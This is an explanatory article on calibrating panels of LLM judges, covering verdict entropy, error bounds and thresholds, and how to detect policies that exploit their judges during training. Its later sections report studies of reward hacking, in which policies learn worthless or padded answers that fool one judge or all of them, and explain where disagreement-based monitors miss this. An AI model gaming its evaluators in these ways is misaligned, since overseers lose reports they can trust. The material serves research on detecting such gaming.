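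Reviewers don't correct every mistake. If they correct half, a missed error has to do twice as much harm to justify a review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm the error would do and how long the review would take. At a 20% review budget, this ranking and one based on risk alone were nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could act on. For a panel of judges, ranking outputs this way makes most sense where vague rules cause many of the splits. A reviewer may be no better able than the judges to settle those cases, and the time would be better spent rewriting the rule.

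### Limiting the error rate of unreviewed verdicts

Neither method guarantees how accurate the unreviewed verdicts will be. An evaluator who needs such a guarantee can set the threshold with a statistical test on labelled outputs. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, did this for judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of one judge's probabilities for "True" and "False", but the method works for a panel's verdict entropy too. Call a verdict *kept* if its entropy is at or below the threshold, so that it stands without review. The steps are:

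1. Choose a limit on the error rate of kept verdicts and a level of confidence, such as 5% and 95%.
2. Have the judge grade a *calibration set*, a random sample of outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Record the entropy of each verdict and whether it was right.
3. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts it would keep, m, and how many of those were wrong, w.
4. From m and w, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
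5. Choose the loosest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is within the limit.

The bound in step 4 is necessary because the observed error rate, w/m, may be low by luck. Badshah and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the error rate R at which w or fewer errors among m verdicts would have a probability of only 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ʷ C(m, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

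C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i verdicts out of m. If none of the kept verdicts was wrong, only the first term remains. Then (1 − R)ᵐ = 0.05, and

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

An evaluator needs at least 59 kept verdicts without an error to support a limit of 5%, because R is 5.03% with 58 and 4.95% with 59. One error raises the requirement to 93 kept verdicts, and two raise it to 124. A limit of 1% requires 299 without an error. These totals include only kept verdicts, so if the threshold keeps a third of outputs, the evaluator has to label about 180 outputs to get 59 kept verdicts.

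Kohli's labelled items show how the test works with votes.

| Verdicts kept | Number kept | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 only | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| 9–0 and 8–1 | 497 | 67 | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| Up to 7–2 | 629 | 116 | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| Up to 6–3 | 773 | 167 | 21.6% | 24.2% |

With a limit of 15%, the evaluator would keep only unanimous verdicts. With a limit of 20%, the evaluator could also keep those with one dissenter. No threshold satisfies a limit of 10%. Unanimous verdicts already have the lowest possible entropy, 0, so if they are wrong too often, the evaluator can make the rule stricter only by changing the measure or the judges.

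### Testing many thresholds

The bound holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. An evaluator who tests hundreds and takes the most convenient one may pick a threshold that passed by luck. One way to correct for this is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. Accept-or-reject panels of five allow only three thresholds, so the correction raises the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5% limit on the error rate only from 59 to 80.

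Badshah and colleagues had far more thresholds to search, because a judge's probabilities can take almost any value and their method uses two thresholds. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and grades the answer again, and the method keeps the new verdict only if it meets the second threshold. For one judge on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the correction cut the share of verdicts kept at a 20% error limit from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts, and they left it out of their main experiments. Even without it, the average error rates on new items stayed within the limits.

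*Trust or Escalate* (2025) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. A threshold whose true error rate is above the limit can be chosen only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The table of Kohli's panels can be read the same way, from the top row down.

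*Trust or Escalate* limits how often a judge disagrees with the majority of human raters when picking the better of two answers. It estimates the judge's confidence by showing it examples of different people's preferences and averaging the resulting probabilities. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then to GPT-4 Turbo, and gets no verdict if that model's confidence is also too low. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, this system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with a threshold chosen from the observed error rate instead of an upper bound on it, gave verdicts on a similar 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. A result near half is roughly what one would expect, because an estimate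 with no safety margin is about as likely to be too low as too high.

### What the guarantee costs and covers

With strict limits, people still have to judge many of the answers. Badshah and colleagues kept between 0% and 21% of verdicts with a limit of 5%, and between 14% and 100% with a limit of 20%, depending on the judge, the dataset and the model that wrote the answers. They could keep many more when the judge had more evidence. With the 20% limit, they kept 7% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on answers to NQ-Open questions when it judged from memory, and 82% when it used web search. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence barely helped on the two datasets where they tried it.

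A better measure of uncertainty also lets the evaluator keep more verdicts. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdicts were correct. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the add-on raised the share of verdicts kept at a 10% limit from 4% to 44%. The limit holds no matter how poor the measure is, because a poor measure only makes it harder to find a threshold that passes.

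The limit applies to the average over all kept verdicts, so errors can still concentrate in one group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows how severe this can be when language models make calls to software tools. If a group supplies a tenth of the kept verdicts, half of that group's verdicts can be wrong while the overall error rate is only 5%. An evaluator who cares about a particular group, such as medical answers, has to calibrate a threshold on that group alone, which requires at least another 59 kept verdicts.

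### Thresholds in use

Many evaluators choose a simple rule without calibrating it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, sent every disagreement among three judges to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra. They had 249 runs in which an AI agent submitted faulty engineering code after checking it, and the judges labelled what had gone wrong with the checks. A run could have several labels, and the judges counted as unanimous only if they chose exactly the same ones. They disagreed on 145 runs, or 58%.

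The rate is high partly because a run counts as a disagreement if the judges split on any type of failure. Even if they had been unanimous on each of the six main types in 86% of runs, they would have agreed on all six in only about 40%, assuming the types were independent. Calculating entropy separately for each type would show which ones caused the disagreements.

Hamdi and colleagues told the fourth model not to take a majority vote. It received the full record of the run and the three judges' reasons, with the judges' names removed, and could add a label that all three had missed. But the design still relies on the unanimous labels, which became final without a further check.

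MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses unanimity in the opposite way. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as excessive praise or a factual error. Analysts were wasting time on false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them. Most evaluators now run one judge several times on the same output and alert analysts only if every run fails it. Split outputs go to a lower-priority record. An entropy threshold would have sent analysts the split outputs and left out the unanimous failures.

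On 2,482 test cases, alerts fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real faults among them rose from 24 (0.6%) to 43 (48.9%). The unanimity rule explains only part of this improvement, because Rohlfs and colleagues also softened the judges' instructions and changed some of the judge models. Requiring more runs to fail an output cannot, on average, find more real faults, so the rise from 24 to 43 must have another cause. When they changed only the number of runs on three of the evaluators, from one to three, alerts fell by about 40%. Most alerts therefore recurred in all three runs, so random noise in the judge was the smaller part of the problem. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions were the main reason for the improvement. They also tuned the system on the same 2,482 cases, so the results on new cases may be worse.

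Counting an output as failed only when every run fails it can hide real faults. A judge that notices a fault 80% of the time would fail the output in all three independent runs only 51% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues checked for this with 570 deliberately severe failures, and the final system caught them all. Some evaluators had only 12 such cases, however, and catching all 12 shows that the detection rate is at least 73.5%, by the same Clopper–Pearson method. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk because separate systems protect pupils in real time, and they advise against using the rule in those systems.

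A third use of thresholds is to save money. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes the items it is least confident about to a more expensive judge. One of the cheap judges was Jev, which returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation. The researchers set each threshold in two ways. They chose an *oracle* threshold on the same items they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the measured accuracy. They chose a *cross-fitted* threshold on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this 50 times.

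Using a cross-fitted threshold instead of an oracle threshold sometimes turned a gain into a loss. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, the Jev cascade beat the best single judge by 0.6 percentage points with an oracle threshold but fell short by 0.9 points with a cross-fitted one. Across nine datasets, the largest gain was 2.0 points with oracle thresholds and 1.5 with cross-fitted ones. Better thresholds would not have helped much, because the expensive judges repeated most of Jev's confident mistakes. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade as accurate as the best language-model judge cost less than half as much.

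### When a calibrated threshold stops working

Every calibrated threshold depends on the labels used to define an error. Badshah and colleagues applied three ways of deciding whether an answer matched the reference to the same set of judge verdicts. On NQ-Open, with a limit of 15%, the judge kept 56% of its verdicts when another model compared the meanings of the two answers. It kept none under the other two methods, which required an exact match or enough words in common, because many correct answers are worded differently from the reference and the judge's correct verdicts on them counted as errors.

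Subjective questions may have no correct label. He, Shan and colleagues examined ratings of 400 descriptions of software changes. Six people scored each description from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the descriptions, and their scores differed by at least two points on 45%. Calibrating on the median score would count a judge as wrong whenever it agreed with a reasonable minority. Suppose 10% of accept-or-reject labels could equally well have gone the other way. Even a perfect judge would then disagree with about 5% of the labels, and no threshold could reliably satisfy a 5% error limit unless it avoided those items. He, Shan and colleagues compare each human rater with the median of the others, which indicates roughly how much agreement one can reasonably expect from a judge.

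A change of judge can also invalidate a threshold, even if the team using the judge did not make the change. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded the model behind the evaluator. The team had to investigate to confirm that the outputs had not become worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* warns that most of its judges ran under model names without a fixed version, so the same request may return a different verdict later. Teams can request a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and can regularly regrade a small set of labelled outputs to detect a change.

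Some changes are harmless. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months and found that the top three results overlapped by only 24–30%. The old thresholds still kept the error rate within its limits because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones. The error rate would exceed its limit only if the verdicts below the threshold became less accurate, and checking for that requires new labels.

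Training a policy on the verdicts is a more serious problem because it shifts the outputs towards what the judges favour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that a policy trained to maximise an imperfect reward tends to concentrate on actions that look good because of errors in the reward. The calibration set came from the policy before training, when outputs that deceived the judges may have been rare. After training, such outputs may be common, and if the judges all give them the same verdict, the entropy is 0 and the threshold does not filter them out.

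*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that the error rate can exceed its original limit by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new outputs, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two. Suppose that, after training, 30% of the kept outputs are of a kind that never occurred before, and the judges are wrong about all of them. The other 70% still have an error rate of 5%. The total error rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, just under the theorem's maximum of 35%.

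Tests with artificially changing data suggest that such failures are a practical concern. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions so that their difficulty changed over time. At a limit of 20%, two methods with fixed calibration exceeded the limit in all ten runs, while the paper's own method, whose guarantee is meant to hold at every point in the sequence, never exceeded it.

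*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each known setting and uses a cautious threshold when it detects an input from outside those settings. During training, each new version of the policy could count as a new setting. But a cautious entropy threshold still keeps unanimous verdicts, the ones training is most likely to have made unreliable. The evaluator therefore needs fresh labels for outputs from each new version, including those with unanimous verdicts. A 5% error limit requires labels for at least 59 kept verdicts per version, and more if any of those verdicts are wrong.

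## When an output exploits one judge

Some tricks work on one judge but not on others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges of mathematics answers the same worthless replies, such as a single opening brace, and the judges differed widely in how often they marked them correct. A panel with one vulnerable judge will tend to split over such a reply, which is the main reason to hope verdict entropy can detect gaming. No published study appears to have tested entropy for this purpose, so the evidence comes from arithmetic and experiments with related measures.

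### Three answers with the same entropy

Suppose five judges, A to E, grade three answers to a question about drug dosage.

| Answer | Judge A | Judges B to E | Panel's verdict | Exploits a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, with a false claim to follow the guidelines that wins over A | Accept | Reject | Reject (right) | Yes |
| Correct dose, from a new guideline that only A knows | Accept | Reject | Reject (wrong) | No |
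| Correct dose, without the disclaimer that A expects | Reject | Accept | Accept (right) | No |

All three answers have a verdict entropy of 0.722 bits, but only the first involves gaming and only the second has a wrong verdict. An evaluator therefore can't infer either problem from that value alone.

Entropy doesn't show which verdict the majority gave or which judge dissented. With both facts, an evaluator can distinguish the third answer, which only A rejected, from the two that only A accepted. An evaluator looking for outputs that fooled a judge into accepting them can then set the third aside.

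The first two answers still look the same, because every judge voted the same way on both. Only an outside check on the dose can tell them apart. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a related limit for numerical scores. It treats each score as the output's true quality plus the judge's error. If the quality were two points higher and every judge's error two points lower, the scores would not change, so the scores alone cannot show how much error the judges share.

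A judge's record can still help an evaluator estimate whether its lone verdict is right. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra labelled far more attempts suspicious than the other three judges did, so a lone "suspicious" from Astra is weaker evidence than one from a judge that rarely uses the label. An evaluator can build a record for judge A by having experts check a sample of the outputs that only A accepted. If 30 out of 40 are bad, the next output that only A accepts is probably bad too.

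Even then, A may just lack knowledge of the pharmacology. To test whether the false claim about guidelines led A to accept the answer, the evaluator can have A grade the answer several times with the claim and several times without it, in case A's verdicts are noisy. If A usually accepts the answer with the claim and rejects it without, the claim led to the acceptance. The evaluator has to guess what the trick is before running this test, and guessing is easier after reading many of the answers that only A accepted.

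### How panel size changes the signal

As the number of judges grows, one fooled judge adds less to the entropy, and at least one judge is more likely to dissent on an honest output. The last column below assumes that each judge independently gets 5% of honest outputs wrong.

| Judges | Entropy with one dissenter | Honest outputs with at least one mistaken judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.918 bits | 14% |
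| 5 | 0.722 bits | 23% |
| 9 | 0.503 bits | 37% |
| 20 | 0.286 bits | 64% |

If an output fools one judge on a panel of three, the entropy is close to its 1-bit maximum, and few honest outputs split the panel this way. A single dissent on a panel of twenty is so common that it gives almost no evidence of gaming.

This dilution helps protect the panel's verdict. Under majority voting, one fooled judge can change the result only if the others are evenly divided. On a panel of five, that produces a three-to-two split, so an evaluator who reviews every such split will see every output that could have passed because of a single fooled judge.

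Averaging scores gives less protection than a majority vote. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one corrupted judge can bias a panel's average without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but on a panel of five, a judge that gives a 5 where it should give a 1 still raises the average by 0.8 points.

Reviewing only three-to-two splits misses outputs that fooled A but the panel rejected four to one. If A is also the training judge, the policy is rewarded for each of these outputs, whatever the panel decides, and learns to produce more of them.

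If the panel excludes the fooled judge, the remaining judges all reject the output and the entropy is 0. Panels often exclude that judge, because developers who train a policy on one judge's verdicts have good reason to evaluate it with others. Entropy can also fall as the gaming spreads. If a policy used to write debatable answers that split the held-out judges, and now writes nonsense that only the training judge accepts, the held-out judges will agree more than before.

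### How many flagged outputs are gamed

Even if every gamed output splits the panel, most of the split outputs may be honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs exploit a judge and an entropy threshold flags all 20. If it also flags a quarter of the 980 honest outputs because judges disagree about them for ordinary reasons, then 245 of the 265 flagged outputs are honest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
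|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Honest | 245 | 735 | 980 |
| Total | 265 | 735 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 265 flagged outputs are gamed, a precision of 7.5%. A reviewer would read about 13 outputs for each one that exploits a judge. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of gamed outputs flagged / share of honest outputs flagged)

The odds of gaming before a flag are 20 to 980, and the ratio in brackets is 1 / 0.25, or 4. A flag therefore quadruples the odds, but they are still only about 1 to 12.

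The threshold already catches every gamed output, so precision can improve only if it flags fewer honest ones. For half of the flagged outputs to be gamed, it would have to flag no more than 20 honest outputs, or about 2% of them. Real panels split far more often than that. Kohli's nine judges split on 68% of the items in his main dataset, and flagging every split at that rate would give a precision of 2.9%.

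Precision also depends on how common gaming is. If training on a judge's verdicts raised the number of gamed outputs from 20 to 300 in 1,000, and the threshold still flagged all of them and a quarter of the rest, its precision would be 63%. To calculate precision, an evaluator needs an estimate of how many outputs are gamed, which the entropy values don't provide.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides perhaps the closest test of disagreement as a warning sign. The researchers used reward models, which give answers numerical scores instead of verdicts. Two of these models were trained on the same human-style preferences, but in a different order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the second model's score from the first's and compared the result with the score of a larger model, which stood in for true quality.

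On ordinary answers, the correlation between this gap and quality was −0.05, so the gap did not help tell good answers from bad. On answers from a policy trained to exploit the first model, the correlation was −0.70, so a larger gap usually meant a worse answer. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative when it is very high but not within the normal range.

The exploiting policy was a favourable case for detection by the score gap, because its training reward rose as the first model's score increased relative to the second's. A policy trained only to raise the first model's score is not rewarded for lowering the second's, and an exploit that works on both models leaves the gap small. Unlike entropy, the gap also shows which model gave the higher score.

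The experiment by Bukharin and colleagues shows that flaws specific to one model are easy to find. They attacked three then-leading reward models, and more than 80% of the attacks succeeded. Some high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

### Comparing the training judge with held-out judges

During training, an evaluator can ask a more useful question than whether the judges disagree, which is whether the training judge has become more generous than judges that the policy never trained on. Let a(t) be the share of outputs that the training judge accepts after t training steps, and h(t) the share that a held-out judge accepts. The gap is

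G(t) = a(t) − h(t)

As in *Rubric Dropout*, the sign of gaming is how much the gap has grown since before training, G(t) − G(0). Lyu and colleagues similarly measure how much an exploit has spread since step 0, so that errors the judge was already making then do not count as gaming.

For two judges, the average entropy equals the share of outputs they disagree on. That is the share only the training judge accepts plus the share only the held-out judge accepts. The gap is the first share minus the second, so it is positive when the training judge accepts more outputs than the held-out judge.

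| | Only training judge accepts | Only held-out judge accepts | Average entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 5% | 0.20 bits | 10 points |
| After training, policy X | 37% | 3% | 0.40 bits | 34 points |
| After training, policy Y | 25% | 15% | 0.40 bits | 10 points |

Average entropy doubles for both policies. For policy Y, the extra disagreements are split equally between the two directions, as they might be if its answers had become more debatable. For policy X, nearly all the disagreements are outputs that only the training judge accepts, and the gap has grown by 24 points. With separate samples of 300 outputs before and after training, the standard error of that change is about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

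Because the gap is an average over many outputs, it avoids much of the base-rate problem. Disagreements unrelated to gaming that were present before training cancel out in the subtraction. The gap doesn't identify which outputs are gamed, but the outputs that only the training judge accepts are a sensible place to look.

The gap can also grow without gaming if the held-out judge is stricter. For example, the training judge might accept any answer worth at least 5 out of 10, while the held-out judge requires a 7. If training improves every answer from a 4 to a 6, the training judge's acceptance rate rises from 0% to 100% and the held-out judge's stays at 0%, so the gap grows to 100 points. Comparing the judges' scores instead of their verdicts reduces this problem. Strictness alone is also a less plausible explanation if the held-out judge's acceptance rate falls while the training judge's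 rises. An expert can review a random sample of the disputed outputs to determine whether gaming or strictness caused the gap.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked such a gap using a flaw they had planted themselves. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and trained the policy on the total. The average gap between the total and the ordinary score was therefore half the share of answers with the feature, unaffected by the noise and differences in strictness that separate two real judges.

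In six of the eight set-ups, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The untrained model scored 31.7 on a separate test of instruction-following. Training without any bonus raised the score to 33.3, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

Wang and colleagues defined the start of gaming as the first step at which the gap passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. On instruction-following tasks, the most common starting step was 116 when the bonus went to particular words and 478 when it went to self-praise. When the bonus went to a particular format, the starting step ranged from 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds. An evaluator who doesn't know the flaw in advance can't count the answers with the feature,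 and should expect the starting step to be even less certain.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence between two real judges. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, the policy's scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from a stronger held-out judge began to fall. Policies trained with judges that did reason fooled the held-out judge as well. When both judges are fooled, the gap between their scores can stay small.

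The comparison is still necessary after adding judges to the training reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising even as checks against the answer key showed the policy's accuracy on mathematics problems falling.

### A test with a weak and a strong training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared training and held-out judges in runs where nobody had planted a flaw. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met.

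They ran the training four times, once in each subject with each of two judges. A held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged answers, but its verdicts had no effect on the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

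Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions in its subject, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers against the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three held-out judges mark it as not met, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of credit newly given by the training judge that all three held-out judges reject.

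Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, weighted 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects those weighted 3 and 1. The exploitation rate is 4/8, or 50%. If the panel also rejects a third criterion by two votes to one, the rate stays at 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues require unanimity to keep the estimate cautious.

Under this definition, the held-out panel's verdict entropy is 0 on every exploited criterion. Adding the training judge to the panel would make the vote three to one and the entropy 0.811 bits. The entropy would be the same on a criterion that only the training judge had marked correctly.

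| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of the credit that judge gave the policy. The share of rejected credit started high, since a judge that often errs will grant some undeserved credit by accident, so the rise is better evidence of gaming than the level. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the effect was not limited to a small policy.

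The rate could also rise because genuine improvements become rarer, so accidental credit makes up a larger share of what is new. The rewards suggest this is not the whole explanation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's reward was still at or near its highest at the end, while the panel's reward for the same answers rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

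Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even the policy that exploited its judge finished well above the untrained model, so a growing gap does not mean that training achieved nothing. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so HealthBench is only partly an outside check.

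Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against labels from medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores passes and fails separately, counting both missed and false cases, and then averages the two scores. Perfect agreement would score 100. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak training judge.

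The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's members, so when it disagrees with the panel, it is less clear which is right than when the weak judge disagrees. This test also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the panel may be less accurate on answers from policies trained against a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 exploited criteria by why the training judge had wrongly given credit. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but did not state, or a claim without its required explanation. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions. Most of this gaming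 would look to a reader like a slightly incomplete answer, not an obvious trick.

Repeatedly running three large judges takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them.

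Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak, whereas the weak judge's reward gave no sign that training should stop. The measure can help decide when to end a run, but it can't identify which answers exploited the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each set-up only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between repeated runs.

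### The same judges with and without a rubric

A policy can also gain credit by exploiting the rubric, even if every judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong training judge by having the three held-out models compare answers from the trained and untrained policies. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

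The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had made the answers more complete but worse in most other respects, and their average length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics plausibly explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. A longer answer is more likely to contain the items on the rubric, and it loses few points for its mistakes.

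The judges had different instructions with and without the rubric, so the reversal alone does not prove that the untrained answers were better. Without the rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. These are reasonable criteria for medical advice, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not have physicians compare the same pairs of answers.

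The gap between training and held-out judges would not have revealed this problem, because both used the same rubric and largely agreed. Entropy would not have revealed it either. On 255 of 500 questions, the three held-out judges were unanimous both with the rubric and without it. On 195 of those 255, they preferred the trained policy's answer with the rubric and the untrained policy's answer without it, but the verdict entropy was 0 both times.

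The conflict was less common on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The same reversal occurred there on 131 of the 391 questions with two unanimous verdicts. The two sets of rubrics differ in other ways too, so a direct test would add criteria for errors and padding to the original rubrics and retrain the policy.

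## When an output exploits what the judges share

Many judges find the same kinds of wrong answer convincing. If training makes such answers more common, verdict entropy can rise and then fall, possibly below its starting level.

Suppose each of three judges independently accepts a wrong answer with probability q. The panel splits if one or two of them accept it, which has a probability of 3q(1 − q)² + 3q²(1 − q), or 3q(1 − q). Every split panel of three has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the expected entropy is

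0.918 × 3q(1 − q)

| Each judge accepts a wrong answer | Expected entropy | Majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.44 bits | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.69 bits | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 0.44 bits | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.25 bits | 97% | 73% |

A rise in entropy from 0.44 to 0.69 bits is a useful warning to an evaluator. But if training continues until q reaches 0.8, entropy falls back to 0.44 bits, even though the panel now passes 90% of the wrong answers instead of 10%.

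Falling entropy can also mean that the answers have improved. Suppose a policy's answers are all wrong and each judge accepts half of them. Training could then teach the policy either to answer correctly or to make more persuasive mistakes, and in both cases each judge might accept 90% of the new answers. Average entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0.25 bits and the panel's pass rate would rise from 50% to 97% in both cases, so distinguishing the two policies requires an outside check.

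Real judges' errors are correlated, which weakens the warning. If the correlation between any two judges' decisions to accept a wrong answer is r, the chance of a split falls to 3q(1 − q)(1 − r). At r = 0.4, close to the average correlation Kohli found between judges' errors, the peak drops from 0.69 to 0.41 bits.

How far along this curve training goes depends on the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using one fixed judge's verdicts as the reward. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge and a policy of half a billion parameters, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. Three judges that each independently accepted wrong answers at these rates would produce an expected entropy of 0.54 bits at the start, 0.69 at the peak and 0.33 at the end. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the share rose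 from 16% to 47%, so expected entropy would rise from 0.37 to 0.69 bits and still be near its peak when training stopped.

Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy. Acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose in all 11 pairings where it was logged, but average accuracy never improved by more than about 4 percentage points. The 7B judge accepted one answer that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

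### Early work with reward models

Researchers had already studied ensembles of reward models as a defence against this problem. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with synthetic preference labels that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and were more cautious.

Their reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But as a policy was trained on one of them to summarise Reddit posts, the models disagreed more and more about how to rank its summaries, especially if they had been pretrained separately. This growing disagreement is the rising part of the curve. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the picks of an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3%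 for an average single model.

But every member of the ensemble rewarded some of the same bad habits. A chat policy came to write about half its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers humans preferred were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimates it for answers far from its training data. A policy can move toward those distant answers, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Average disagreement can therefore rise while the models all reward the habit that is spreading.

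### A model trained on its own verdicts

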